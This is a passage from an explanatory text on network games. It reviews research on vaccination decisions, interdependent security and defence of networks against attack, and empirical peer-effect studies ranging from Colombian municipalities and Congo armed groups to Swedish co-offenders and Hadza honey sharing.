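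Players vaccinated 53 per cent of the time, with elderly players doing so 62 per cent of the time and young players 47 per cent. Players were less likely to vaccinate when more of the others had done so in the previous round, with an estimated drop of 19 percentage points between nobody else having vaccinated and everybody else having done so. Players who had caught flu earlier in the game were more likely to vaccinate, but the number of others infected in the previous round made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for vaccination.

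People did free ride, but in low-risk rounds they did so less than payoffs alone would suggest. In those rounds, an unvaccinated player's risk was 70 per cent if one in ten players vaccinated and 10 per cent if two did. In a group of ten, an equilibrium in which nobody randomises therefore has only two or three vaccinated players, compared with seven or eight in high-risk rounds. The students vaccinated at a rate of 40 per cent in low-risk rounds and 67 per cent in high-risk rounds, the latter slightly below the prediction.

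### Friends at Harvard

Friends often resemble one another, so similar choices among friends do not prove that they influenced each other. *Social Networks and Vaccination Decisions* (Rao, Kremer and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem because Harvard assigned students to twelve residential houses by lottery. Four of the houses held free flu clinics in the autumn of 2003, and living in one of them raised a student's chance of vaccination by 15 percentage points.

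Among students in houses without clinics, those with an additional 10 per cent of their friends in houses with clinics were 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to get vaccinated. This estimate excludes vaccinations at the houses with clinics, so it doesn't merely reflect the convenience of getting vaccinated while visiting a friend. Rao and colleagues estimate that if an additional 10 per cent of a student's friends got vaccinated, the student's chance of doing so would rise by 5.5 to 8.8 percentage points. This larger estimate assumes that a clinic in a friend's house affects the student only through the friend's vaccination. It is probably too high, because a friend who skips the vaccine may still mention the clinic.

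Students were more likely to get vaccinated when their friends did, the opposite of what free riding predicts. The lottery makes this strong evidence that friends influenced students' decisions, although the study covers only one university in one flu season.

A survey of 167 students in two houses without clinics suggests why. Having an additional 10 per cent of friends in houses with clinics raised the health value that students placed on the vaccine by an average of $5. The effect was largest for students who had not had flu in the past three years and very small for the others. Rao and colleagues used this difference to separate learning about the vaccine from other kinds of influence, assuming that having had flu changes only how much people learn from friends. They attribute more than three-quarters of the effect on students without recent flu to learning. The rest, which includes peer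 pressure, was too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

An earlier version of the study, by Rao, Mobius and Rosenblat, also found that friends went to the same clinics more often than chance would explain, which suggests that they coordinated. In the survey, 37 per cent of vaccinated students said they had gone to a clinic with friends.

### Free riding, learning, norms and altruism

The experiment and the field study measured different things. Ibuka and colleagues told their players exactly how well the vaccine worked, so players had nothing to learn about it from each other. The groups were also so small that two vaccinations could reduce the risk from 80 to 10 per cent. At Harvard, students were unsure about the vaccine, and each friend was only one of many people who might infect them.

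Students in the survey believed on average that the vaccine lowered their risk of flu from 44 to 16 per cent and that a case of flu would cost them about $102. For free riding to cancel the extra $5 of perceived value, an additional 10 per cent of friends in houses with clinics would have to cut a student's risk from 44 to about 36 per cent. For a student with eight or nine friends, 10 per cent is less than one person. Learning can therefore easily outweigh free riding among friends, even if every student reasons as Bauch and Earn assume.

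Free riding should matter more when people respond to the level of disease in a whole country. *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (Bauch and Bhattacharyya, 2012) combines free riding with social learning in a model of two scares in England and Wales, over the whooping cough vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The model fitted the coverage data from both fairly well. *Statistical physics of vaccination* describes a model in which parents learn from health authorities as well as from each other. This model explained a rapid rise in measles vaccination in Italy much better than models in which parents only copy each other.

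Some people may simply want to do what others do. Bodine-Baron, Nowak and colleagues added this wish to a model with free riding in *Conforming and Nonconforming Peer Effects in Vaccination Decisions* and found that voluntary coverage could be above or below the best level for society. Galizzi, Lau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions* that publicity about high coverage can raise or lower uptake, because some people will want to join the majority and others will feel safe without the vaccine.

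People who refuse a vaccine are not necessarily selfish. Basili, Muscillo and Pin (2022), in *No-vaxxers are different in public good games*, surveyed 1,482 people in Italy during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign and had them play a public goods game for money. The 12 per cent who refused the vaccine contributed less because they expected less from others, not because they cared less about them. A pure free rider who expected few others to vaccinate would be more willing to get vaccinated. The refusers look more like the conditional cooperators in laboratory experiments, although the survey cannot show that distrust caused their refusal.

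People may also vaccinate to protect others. During a 2013 polio outbreak in Israel, infections caused no symptoms, and the authorities ran a vaccination campaign mainly to stop the virus from spreading. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* compared several game models with a survey of 1,015 parents. The best-fitting model assumed that parents care about others but only some understand that the campaign is meant to protect others. Appeals to altruism may thus fail because people do not know whom a vaccine helps.

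The 2026 review *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* notes that vaccination can resemble a coordination game, a snowdrift game or a public goods game with a threshold, depending on the disease, the vaccine and social norms. For flu, there is stronger evidence that friends' vaccination decisions are complements than that they are substitutes.

If friends copy each other's refusals as well as their vaccinations, coverage can be high on average but low in some places, where outbreaks can still happen. With an R0 of 3, 67 per cent of people need to be vaccinated to stop the disease spreading. Two separate towns with coverage of 90 and 50 per cent have an average of 70, but the disease can still spread in the second town. *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks* (Ndeffo Mbah, Liu and colleagues, 2012) suggests that imitation may help explain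 measles outbreaks in countries that offer the vaccine to everyone. Rao and colleagues mention a Dutch religious community that opposed vaccination and had a polio epidemic in 1992.

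## Security investment and attacks on networks

Whether investments in protection are substitutes or complements depends largely on whether protection also stops the harm that others pass on. A vaccine works against infection from any source, so people need it less when their contacts have it. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still be hit by a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline, so its screening is worth more when other airlines screen too. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta in a bag that changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

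### Protection that covers only one route

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models two airlines that each decide whether to pay for screening. An explosion costs an airline 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 0.2 probability of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 0.1 probability of passing one to the other airline. Screening removes both risks but does not stop bombs passed on by the other airline. A second explosion adds nothing to the loss. If screening costs 190, an airline's expected loss, including that cost, is as follows.

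| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | 190 | 190 + 100 = 290 |
| Airline does not screen | 200 | 200 + (0.8 × 100) = 280 |

Each airline does best by matching the other's choice on screening, so there are two equilibria, one in which both screen and lose 190 each, and one in which neither screens and they lose 280 each.

If the other airline screens, screening saves 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. If it doesn't, there is a 10 per cent chance that a bomb from that airline will destroy the plane anyway, so screening is worth 10 per cent less, or 180. Both airlines screen if the cost is below 180, and neither does if it is above 200. Between 200 and 280 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because neither screens although both would be better off if both did.

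Adding airlines barely changes these thresholds, because a bomb can explode only once and is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are more of them. With ten airlines, the lower threshold is 180.9. A computer virus, by contrast, can spread from one unprotected machine to every other machine on an internal network, including those with protection against outside attacks. With the same probabilities, protecting a computer is worth 200 × 0.9^m when m others are unprotected. On a network of 50 computers, protection is worth 200 if everyone else has it and only about 1 if nobody else does. Fires in apartment buildings fall between these two cases. They usually damage only nearby floors, so the incentive to install sprinklers does not vanish in a very tall building.

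When security investments are complements, persuading some owners to invest can also tip the whole group from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose ten computers share a network and protection costs 150. If nobody else has protection, it is worth only 77 to an owner, so nobody buys it. If seven owners are persuaded to buy it, each of the remaining three has two unprotected neighbours, so protection is worth 162 and they buy it too. Nobody then has a reason to stop, because protection is worth 200 when everyone else has it.

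### Protection that blocks every route

According to Kunreuther and Heal, El Al was the only airline that screened transferred bags as well as its own. If both airlines in the example could do this, screening would save an airline 200 if the other also screened and 280 if it didn't. One airline's screening would then be a substitute for the other's, and if screening cost 240, exactly one airline would screen.

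Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy (2005) studied what is now called the inoculation game. The owner of each computer in a network either pays C to install protection or risks losing L if the computer is infected. A virus starts at a random computer and, if that computer is unprotected, infects every computer it can reach without passing through a protected one. With n computers, an unprotected computer in a connected group of k unprotected ones has a k/n chance of infection. Its owner therefore prefers to install protection if k is greater than Cn/L.

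In a star of 100 computers with L = 1 and C = 0.99, owners want protection if their group has more than 99 members. If one outer computer is protected, the other 99 form a group in which each has an expected loss of 0.99, so none of their owners gains by buying protection. The owner of the protected computer keeps the protection because without it the group would have 100 members. This is an equilibrium with a total cost of 99. If only the centre is protected, the total cost is 1.98, made up of 0.99 for protection and an expected loss of 0.01 for each of the 99 outer computers.

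The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For this star, it is 99/1.98 = 50. The lowest-cost arrangement is also an equilibrium, because the centre's owner would certainly be infected without protection.

DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023), in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, prove that the price of anarchy is at most of the order of √(nΔ), where n is the number of computers and Δ is the largest degree in the network. This bound is of order n on a star and √n on a ring. They differ because protecting the centre of a star of 100 computers splits the rest into 99 separate pieces, while a protected computer on a ring has only two neighbours to separate.

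Cheaper protection does not remove the bad equilibria. DiCicco and colleagues show that a star of n computers has an equilibrium in which every owner randomises over whether to buy protection. If protection costs C and an infection costs L, the total cost of this equilibrium is nC for any C between L/n and L. With 100 computers and L = 1, lowering C from 0.99 to 0.5 still leaves a total cost of 50, while protecting only the centre costs 1.49. The way the virus spreads matters more than the cost of protection. If a computer catches the virus only from two infected neighbours, an outer computer on a star is at risk only if the virus starts there, and the price of anarchy no longer grows with the size of the star.

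### Gatekeepers

In the inoculation game, protection is all or nothing. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, let each player choose a probability of being immune, with higher probabilities costing more. When the attack starts at a random node, one player's protection again reduces the others' incentive to invest. If everyone's investment is small, everyone invests less than would be best for the group.

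The players who invest most in security are not always those whose investment would most help the group. Suppose a connecting node joins two hubs, and each hub has three outer neighbours. An infection that starts at a random node passes through fewer nodes on average to reach the connector than to reach any other node, so the connector has the strongest incentive to invest. But each hub lies on the only path between 18 pairs of other nodes, compared with 16 for the connector, so the group would do best if the hubs invested most. Acemoglu and colleagues call nodes that lie between others in this way gatekeepers. A player's incentive to invest depends on how well gatekeepers shield that player, while the benefit to the group depends on how many others the player shields.

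### Attackers who choose their targets

A burglar who sees an alarm may try the house next door. Suppose a burglar will rob one of ten identical houses, causing a loss of 1,000, and avoids houses with a visible alarm, which costs 150. If nobody has an alarm, each household expects to lose 100, so an alarm isn't worth buying. If six have one, each of the other four expects to lose 250, so they buy alarms too. Once all ten have alarms, nobody wants to remove theirs, because the only house without one would be robbed. Each household then pays 150, although it would expect to lose only 100 if nobody had an alarm.

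The same effect arises when an attacker chooses where to start an infection. In the second part of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the attacker sees everyone's security and aims to infect as many nodes as possible. A player who invests more still protects others from infections that would have passed through that player, but also makes the others more likely to be targeted. Investments are therefore partly strategic complements, and players may invest too much. This can happen even on symmetric networks such as rings, where random attacks always lead to too little investment in the symmetric equilibrium.

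Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, in *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design*, find that a connected network with few links can be best when people tend to invest too little in security, while a network split into separate parts can be best when they tend to invest too much.

### Which nodes to defend

A single defender who controls the whole network avoids these conflicts of interest. *Attack, defence and contagion in networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models a designer who chooses the links and how to allocate defence, and an adversary who then attacks. In many circumstances, the best design is a star with all the defence at its centre, though several hubs or separate components are sometimes better.

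Most defenders have to work with the network they have. Dziubiński and Goyal (2017), in *How do you defend a network?*, assume that a protected node is immune, that an attack always destroys an unprotected one, and that larger connected groups are worth disproportionately more. If a connected group of x nodes is worth x², a star of four nodes is worth 16. Losing an outer node reduces this to 9, but losing the centre leaves three separate nodes worth 3 in total. If protection costs 3.5 per node, the best defence depends on the attacker's cost per attacked node.

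| Attacker's cost per node | Defender protects | Attacker destroys | Value left, minus cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | All four | Nothing | 2 |
| 1 to 5 | Nothing | The centre | 3 |
| 5 to 7 | The centre | One outer node | 5.5 |
| 7 to 13 | The centre | Nothing | 12.5 |
| Above 13 | Nothing | Nothing | 16 |

Making attacks more expensive can lead the defender to protect more nodes or fewer. When an attack costs between 1 and 5, it is cheap enough for the attacker to eliminate the outer nodes around a protected centre, so protecting the centre is a waste.

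On larger networks, the most damaging attacks usually split the network by destroying a set of nodes. The defender can block such an attack by protecting one node in the set, but leaving a critical node exposed is sometimes better. Suppose seven nodes form three linked pairs and a central node linked to all six others. A connected group of n nodes is worth n², attacking costs 4 per node, and protection costs 6 per node. If the defender protects nothing, the attacker destroys the centre and stops, because breaking up a pair would cost 4 and reduce the remaining value by only 3. The three pairs are worth 12. On a star or a complete network of seven nodes, the defender's best choice is to protect every node, which leaves 49 − 42 = 7.

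Dziubiński and Goyal also consider nodes that choose their own protection, as airports choose their security checks. Each surviving node receives an equal share of its group's value. Nodes' protection choices are substitutes within a set whose loss would split the network, because one protected node is enough to prevent the split. They are complements across such sets, because protecting one set is of little use if the attacker can split the network elsewhere.

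For example, suppose two linked hubs have four outer neighbours each, the attack cost is 20 and the protection cost is 8. If both hubs protect themselves, nobody attacks and each hub gets 100/10 − 8 = 2. If only one does, the attacker destroys the other and the protected hub gets 25/5 − 8 = −3. It is therefore also an equilibrium for neither hub to protect itself. The attacker then destroys both hubs, and the total payoff is 8, compared with 84 when both are protected.

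### Building links under threat of attack

People can also respond to a threat by changing their links. In a model that Sanjeev Goyal and four colleagues published in 2016, each player can buy links and immunity. An attacker then infects one node, and the infection destroys every unprotected node it reaches. Each survivor receives 1 for every surviving node they can reach, including themselves.

Suppose 100 players form a star with an immune centre, each outer player buys the link to the centre, and links and immunity cost 6 each. The attacker can destroy only one outer player, so the other 99 players can still reach each other and the total payoff is 99² − 600 = 9,201. This is an equilibrium because the centre would be destroyed along with everyone else if it gave up immunity, while immunity would cost an outer player 6 and remove only a risk of about 1 in 99 of being destroyed.

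Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (2025) prove in *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* that such good outcomes are general in this model. As the number of players n grows, the total payoff in any equilibrium with at least one link and one immune player falls short of n² by at most a fixed multiple of n. The same is true without an attacker. Goyal and colleagues had proved only that the shortfall grows no faster than n^(5/3). The new result covers attackers who choose targets at random, those who destroy as many nodes as possible, and those who minimise the survivors' total payoff.

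The preceding result does not cover every attacker. Doubez and colleagues construct an attacker that chooses targets in a way that allows an equilibrium with nine connected players and all the others isolated. With 100 players and the same costs, the total payoff is 117. The attacker destroys only one isolated player, but the threat of attack keeps the rest apart. Without that threat, an isolated player could pay 6 for a link to the group of nine and reach ten players, counting itself, instead of one.

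Equilibria with no links also exist when a link costs more than 1, because a link to an isolated player brings a benefit of only 1. The theorem excludes these equilibria, so it shows that networks that form are robust but does not show that any will form.

### How little evidence there is

These models have far less evidence behind them than models of vaccination do. Kunreuther and Heal ended their paper by calling for studies of why some organisations invest in security and others don't. *How to Defend a Network?*, an earlier version of Dziubiński and Goyal's paper, applied their theory to the US airport network and the London Underground. This shows which nodes should be protected according to the theory, but doesn't test how anyone behaves.

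The best field evidence concerns LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it deters them from stealing cars in general. Kunreuther and Heal report that a 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that, in high-crime areas, an additional LoJack benefited society by up to 15 times its cost. Car owners who installed one received less than a tenth of the benefit. This is strong evidence that people have too little reason to buy protection that helps others. It does not show whether owners are more likely to buy LoJack when others do, which would make their purchases complements, or less likely, which would make them substitutes.

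The Innsbruck experiments give some indirect guidance on security investment. In their game of complements, a little doubt about the network was enough to make joint action unravel, and airlines and computer owners often don't know how well their partners are protected.

### What subsidies, insurance and rules can repair

When protection is a complement, a small intervention may be enough to get everyone to protect themselves. In the airline example, a fine of just over 10 for not screening makes screening the best choice whatever the other airline does, so nobody pays the fine. Alternatively, the government could offer one airline a subsidy of just over 10 to screen, and the other would follow without a subsidy. Heal and Kunreuther prove in *Interdependent Security: A General Model* that the smallest group that can tip everyone else into protecting themselves is also the cheapest one to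 persuade.

Insurance works less well if each airline has its own insurer. If an airline's partner does not screen, screening reduces the airline's own expected claims by only 180, so its insurer would not cut the premium by enough to cover the 190 cost of screening. An insurer that covered both airlines could require both to screen, which would reduce expected claims by 280 per airline. Insurance can make things worse if the insurer cannot check who screens, because insured airlines would have less reason to avoid a loss.

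Making airlines liable for bombs in bags they transfer to other airlines would give them a reason to screen, but only if courts could establish where a bomb came from. After Lockerbie, tracing the bomb took many months of forensic work. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could instead require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't.

When protection is a substitute, it matters more who receives the help. On the star of 100 computers, the centre's owner is indifferent about protection in the bad equilibrium, so even a tiny subsidy would persuade them to buy it. The owner of the protected outer computer would then drop their protection, and the total cost would fall from 99 to 1.98. The same subsidy for another outer computer would save only about 1. On large networks, a planner may struggle to find the right computers, since finding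 the cheapest arrangement is NP-hard. Aspnes and colleagues prove this and give a fast method for finding an arrangement whose cost is within a factor of order (log n)² of the lowest.

Players could also share the cost of protecting a well-placed neighbour. *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model* (Collins, 2011) shows that this helps on a ring. With 100 computers, L = 1 and C = 0.25, the best equilibrium when owners pay only for themselves and don't randomise has seven protected computers and a total cost of 14.1. If owners can share costs, there is an equilibrium where every fifth computer is protected and each group of five splits the cost of protecting it. The total is then 8.2, the lowest possible. This equilibrium is fragile because an unprotected owner who stopped paying would be no worse off, but Collins notes that protecting slightly fewer computers avoids this. The arrangement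 also requires owners to know whose protection they depend on.

If protection mainly diverts attacks to others, subsidising it can do harm. In the burglar example, a subsidy of 60 would reduce the price of an alarm to 90, and all ten households would buy one. The households and the government would together spend 1,500 to prevent a loss of 1,000. The case for subsidising hidden protection such as LoJack is much stronger, because a thief who cannot see it has no reason to move on to the next car.

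## Evidence from real networks

An experimenter decides who is linked to whom, but outside the laboratory people mostly choose their own contacts. Suppose a survey finds that students with hard-working friends also work hard. The friends may influence one another, but they may also have become friends because they were already studious, or they may have the same strict teacher.

*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) calls a related difficulty the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour both influences its members and results from what they do. Seeing the two change together therefore doesn't show which causes which, just as watching a person and a mirror image move together doesn't show which one causes the other to move.

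The problem remains even if nobody chose their friends and there is no teacher, because friends can affect a student through what they do or what they have. Suppose each hour of private tutoring leads a student to study an hour more. In one class, students also add half of the class's average study time. In another, they ignore how much the others study, but add an hour for each hour of tutoring the class receives on average, because classmates pass on what their tutors taught them. If the average is two hours of tutoring, a student with three hours will study for five hours in either class. Paying a few students to study more would get the rest to study more only in the first class, but researchers cannot use data on tutoring and studying to tell which class is which.

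### Friends of friends

Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, showed how networks can separate the effect of friends' behaviour from the direct effect of friends' circumstances, such as tutoring. Suppose students respond to the average of their own friends instead of the whole class. Ann is friends with Ben, and Ben with Carla, but Ann and Carla are not friends. If Ann gets an hour of tutoring and friends respond to each other's studying, Ben studies 20 minutes more and Carla 10. If only friends' tutoring matters, Ben studies 30 minutes more and Carla's studying does not change. Carla's extra 10 minutes must therefore have come through Ben's studying. Statisticians call Ann's tutoring an instrument because it changes Ben's studying and can affect Carla only through that change.

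The method needs an accurate list of friends. Suppose the survey missed that Ann and Carla are friends, and only friends' tutoring matters. Ann's hour of tutoring then adds 30 minutes to Ben's studying and 30 to Carla's. A researcher who believes that Ann and Carla are strangers would conclude that Carla matches Ben minute for minute, though his studying does not affect hers. Manski had already found that researchers cannot infer a group's influence without knowing in advance who belongs to the group.

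Friends of friends also don't help researchers measure peer effects if people choose friends for reasons the researcher cannot see. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, in *Peer Effects in Networks*, review how economists deal with this problem. Some study contacts assigned at random, or random events that affect some people's contacts and not others'. The Harvard housing lottery in the vaccination study created events of the second kind. Others follow the same people over time or model how links form.

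### Neighbours on a map

*State Capacity and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, García-Jimeno and Robinson, 2015) studies 1,017 Colombian municipalities. Municipalities cannot choose their neighbours, and about 85 per cent of Colombia's date from before 1900. The paper measures local government by the number of its offices, such as schools, health posts and tax offices. These can benefit people across the border, so a municipality might free ride on its neighbours. It might also do more when they do more, for example because its voters see what neighbouring municipalities provide, or because no municipality can defeat a criminal gang alone. The paper models each municipality's best reply as a linear function of what its neighbours provide, and estimates from the data whether the effect is positive or negative.

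Neighbours share terrain and often the same armed conflicts, so similar governments would be weak evidence that they influence each other. The researchers' instruments were the officials and agencies that Spain had placed in each area by 1794 and the area's distance to colonial roads. Those roads included flights of steps unsuited to horses or carts, and much of the network was later abandoned. Spain also concentrated its officials in towns that controlled the surrounding area, so a town with many officials usually had neighbours with few. A neighbour's colonial history therefore helps predict its government today but is only weakly related to conditions next door.

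The decisions were complements. If one neighbour went from 10 offices to 21, a typical municipality would add about 1.5 per cent to its own. Neighbours' offices also raised living standards across the border, though one neighbour's offices had only about a tenth of the effect of a municipality's own. The benefits spill over as in the local public good game, but municipalities respond by providing more, which is the opposite of what that game assumes. As a check, the researchers looked for effects of neighbours' local offices on primary school enrolment and vaccination, which the national government controls, and found none.

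Acemoglu and colleagues then simulated raising every municipality with fewer than ten offices, the median, to ten. The share of people above the poverty line in the median municipality would rise from 57 to 60 per cent if the others did not respond, and to 68 per cent if all municipalities responded to one another. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the weak response to each neighbour. An average municipality has 5.5 neighbours, so if all of them added 10 per cent, it would add about 1.1 per cent. Feedback of that size would enlarge a general increase by about an eighth, but the simulated gain nearly quadruples. Municipalities with very close neighbours respond more than average, but the evidence is much stronger for the sign of the response than for the size of this gain.

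### Allies and enemies in the Congo

Armed groups choose their allies and enemies. König, Rohner and colleagues (2017), in *Networks in Conflict*, studied 80 groups that fought in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1998 and 2010. In their model, groups compete for a prize such as territory or natural resources, and a group's share depends on its strength, which is its own fighting plus a fraction of its allies' fighting, minus a fraction of its enemies'. A group fights more to make up for an increase in an enemy's fighting, but can free ride when an ally fights more. Fighting by neutral groups should make no difference.

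The links between groups came from expert accounts and, for smaller groups, from battle records. Two groups counted as enemies if they had clashed at least twice and never fought on the same side. On average, a group had 2.4 allies and 2.95 enemies. A group's effort was measured by the number of clashes it took part in each year.

Groups may fight more at the same time for a common reason, so the study used rainfall as an instrument. In a wet year, farming pays better, which makes recruits harder to find, and muddy roads hinder fighting. Rain in an enemy's home area should affect a group only through the enemy, after controlling for rain in the group's own area. The analysis also compared each group with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between groups.

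A group took part in about 8 more clashes for every 100 extra clashes its enemies fought, and about 11 fewer for every 100 extra clashes its allies fought. Fighting by neutral groups made no measurable difference. Allies' fighting had also appeared to have no effect when rainfall was not used as an instrument. A clash between a group and its enemy counts for both, which may inflate the estimated effect of enemies' fighting. A battle that allies fight side by side also counts for both, but this would hide free riding, so the evidence that allies free ride is more convincing.

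For these estimates, the researchers treated each year as a separate game without reputations or revenge, and mostly treated alliances as fixed. Some alliances did change. Rwanda and Uganda, for example, began the war as allies but fought each other in 1999 and 2000, so the researchers counted Rwanda as two groups, one before the break and one after. When they let groups enter and leave the war, the signs of the estimates stayed the same.

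König and colleagues also used the model to simulate policies. Removing all foreign groups would reduce fighting by 27 per cent if the other groups kept the same allies and enemies, and by 41 per cent if they changed them as the model predicts. Arms embargoes would do little, because other groups would fight more. Reconciling two enemies could sometimes prevent far more violence than the two had inflicted on each other. The data support the model's account of how groups respond to each other, but nobody has observed these policies in practice.

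### Research partners and rivals

Two firms can collaborate on research while competing in the market. *R&D Networks* (König, Liu and Zenou, 2019) models a firm that produces more when its research partners do, because their discoveries lower its costs, and less when other firms in its industry produce more. The data cover 1,186 American firms between 1967 and 2006, and the researchers assumed that each research alliance lasts five years.

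A firm produced about $1.1 million more for every extra $100 million that a partner produced, and about $1.9 million less for every extra $100 million that a rival produced. The partner estimate is less robust. When the researchers compared different firms instead of following each firm over time, it was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

Firms may also form alliances when they expect to grow. The researchers therefore predicted alliances from earlier ones, common partners, similar patents, and whether two firms shared a city or an industry. They used these predictions to build instruments. With these instruments, the estimated partner effect was about five times as large but much less precise. The estimated rival effect was between $1.1 million and $2 million in every version. The evidence that rivals' outputs are substitutes is thus stronger than the evidence that partners'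 outputs are complements.

The observed alliance network is also incomplete. König and colleagues could match only about 26 per cent of the firms in the alliance records to company accounts, which exist mainly for firms listed on a stock exchange. Any alliance between a listed firm and a small unlisted one is therefore missing. They report that their estimates remain robust when they consider the bias this may cause.

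They also calculated the best research subsidies. Paying every firm the same rate would raise total welfare (profits plus consumers' gains) by up to 3.5 per cent, compared with up to 80 per cent for a separate rate for each firm. The gap fits the theory that targeting matters when players are rivals, but it is calculated from the model. The model assumes that alliances would not change and that a firm's research effort rises one for one with its output, which the estimates do not test.

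### Deaths among co-offenders

The key-player formula finds the person whose removal would reduce total effort the most. In *Key Players in Co-Offending Networks*, a study of crime in Sweden, Zenou and Lindquist estimated that each extra crime by a co-offender raises a person's own crimes by 0.17. If everyone has one co-offender, anything that makes crime more attractive has a total effect 1/(1 − 0.17), or about 1.2, times its direct effect. With three co-offenders each, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.51), or about 2.

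*Spillovers in Criminal Networks* (Lindquist, Patacchini and colleagues, 2024) replaced that study with one of actual removals. Swedish police records for 2010 to 2012 include 108,018 people suspected of committing a crime with someone else, of whom 679 died. The researchers excluded 30 deaths from assault, which were the most likely to be connected with the network's own crimes, and compared survivors' suspected offences before and after the other deaths.

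Offences by people who had been suspected together with the deceased fell by 47 per cent, compared with 15 per cent among people two links away and 8 per cent among people three links away. The linear model predicts this kind of decline with distance. Among direct partners, offences committed with others fell by 94 per cent and offences committed alone by 31 per cent. When the researchers assigned the deaths to other people at random, the effect disappeared.

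Key-player calculations usually assume that the survivors form no new links. In this network, survivors only partly replaced their dead co-offenders, and the average number of co-offenders fell by 24 per cent.

The death of someone with many direct partners reduced total crime more than three times as much as the death of someone with few, and about twice as much as the death of a very active offender. These results support the claim by Ballester and colleagues that the most active player need not be the key player, but they do not test the formula behind it, since the researchers compared simpler measures. The number of direct partners predicted the reduction best, because the effects faded quickly and few of the networks were very large.

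The study also tested whether offenders judge the risk of conviction partly from what happens to their partners. If they do, losing a partner whose record had made conviction seem unlikely should make crime look riskier. The effects were in the predicted direction but small.

A death can also frighten survivors or lead them to change their lives, and this effect would probably fade with distance too. If police persuade a central offender to move away, crime may therefore fall by less than these figures suggest.

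### Honey in the Hadza camps

Theories of cooperation in which players copy each other rely on cooperators tending to interact with each other. In *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers* (2012), Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues looked for this pattern among 205 Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. They asked participants whom they would like to live with in their next camp and to whom they would give honey. They also ran a public goods game in which participants could donate sticks of honey.

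Each additional stick a person donated was associated with 0.13 more sticks from each of their preferred campmates and 0.21 more from each person they would give honey to. In the honey network, it was also associated with 0.15 more sticks from each friend of a friend. Donations varied more between camps, and less within them, than they would have if shuffled at random. Closeness in the network predicted similar donations about as well as kinship or living in the same camp.

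As a rough model, suppose that giving a stick lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises a friend's by b. Someone who gives one more stick receives 0.13b or 0.21b more from friends on average, so the donor comes out ahead only if b is more than about five to eight times c. With smaller benefits, this level of assortment would help cooperation but could not sustain it alone.

The study cannot show what caused the assortment, because it measured ties and donations only once. People in the same camp may have similar habits, but people still resembled their preferred campmates in how much they donated after the researchers accounted for differences between camps. The remaining explanations are that friends influence each other or that people prefer others like themselves. People who donated more were not named as friends more often, so the Hadza do not simply all prefer cooperators. In the experiments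 where players chose their partners, however, they tended to link to people with good records. Those players could see each other's past choices and lost money by linking to the wrong person, whereas the Hadza lost nothing by naming a campmate.

*Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, a follow-up by Smith, Larroucau and colleagues, found that assortment persists even though people often move between camps, so it is not just left over from groups that formed long ago. Either people keep finding others like themselves or they adapt to the people they live with. Only adaptation would make cooperation spread from person to person, as in the copying models.

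The Hadza networks also have features that the simplest models leave out. A few people receive many more nominations than chance would produce, and clustering is high. Clustering averaged 0.41 in the honey network, compared with less than 0.01 in random networks with the same number of people and links.

### What the estimates take for granted

All the estimated games assume that players are at a Nash equilibrium and that their best replies are linear or nearly so. The data could have contradicted some predictions but did not. For example, they could have shown that allies in the Congo encouraged each other to fight, or that neutral groups mattered. The estimates do not show whether players calculate best replies. In the laboratory, participants came close to equilibrium by responding to how many neighbours they had, and players doing the same in the field could produce similar data on total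 effort.

Bramoullé and colleagues note that researchers generally cannot infer the payoffs behind a best reply from the data. Students may work more when their friends do because studying together is more productive, or because they dislike being different. Both explanations can produce the same linear best reply, but they have different implications for policy. A friend who works harder makes a student better off if studying together is more productive, but can make a student who only wants to fit in worse off by setting a pace they would not have chosen. Evidence that efforts are complements is therefore not enough to determine whether encouraging more effort would benefit the players.

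These studies also do not test the theory's predictions about multiple equilibria, such as which neighbours give and which free ride. In Colombia, every municipality had some local government, and the estimated responses between neighbours were far too weak to allow more than one equilibrium. Testing these predictions would require networks in which neighbours respond much more strongly to one another.
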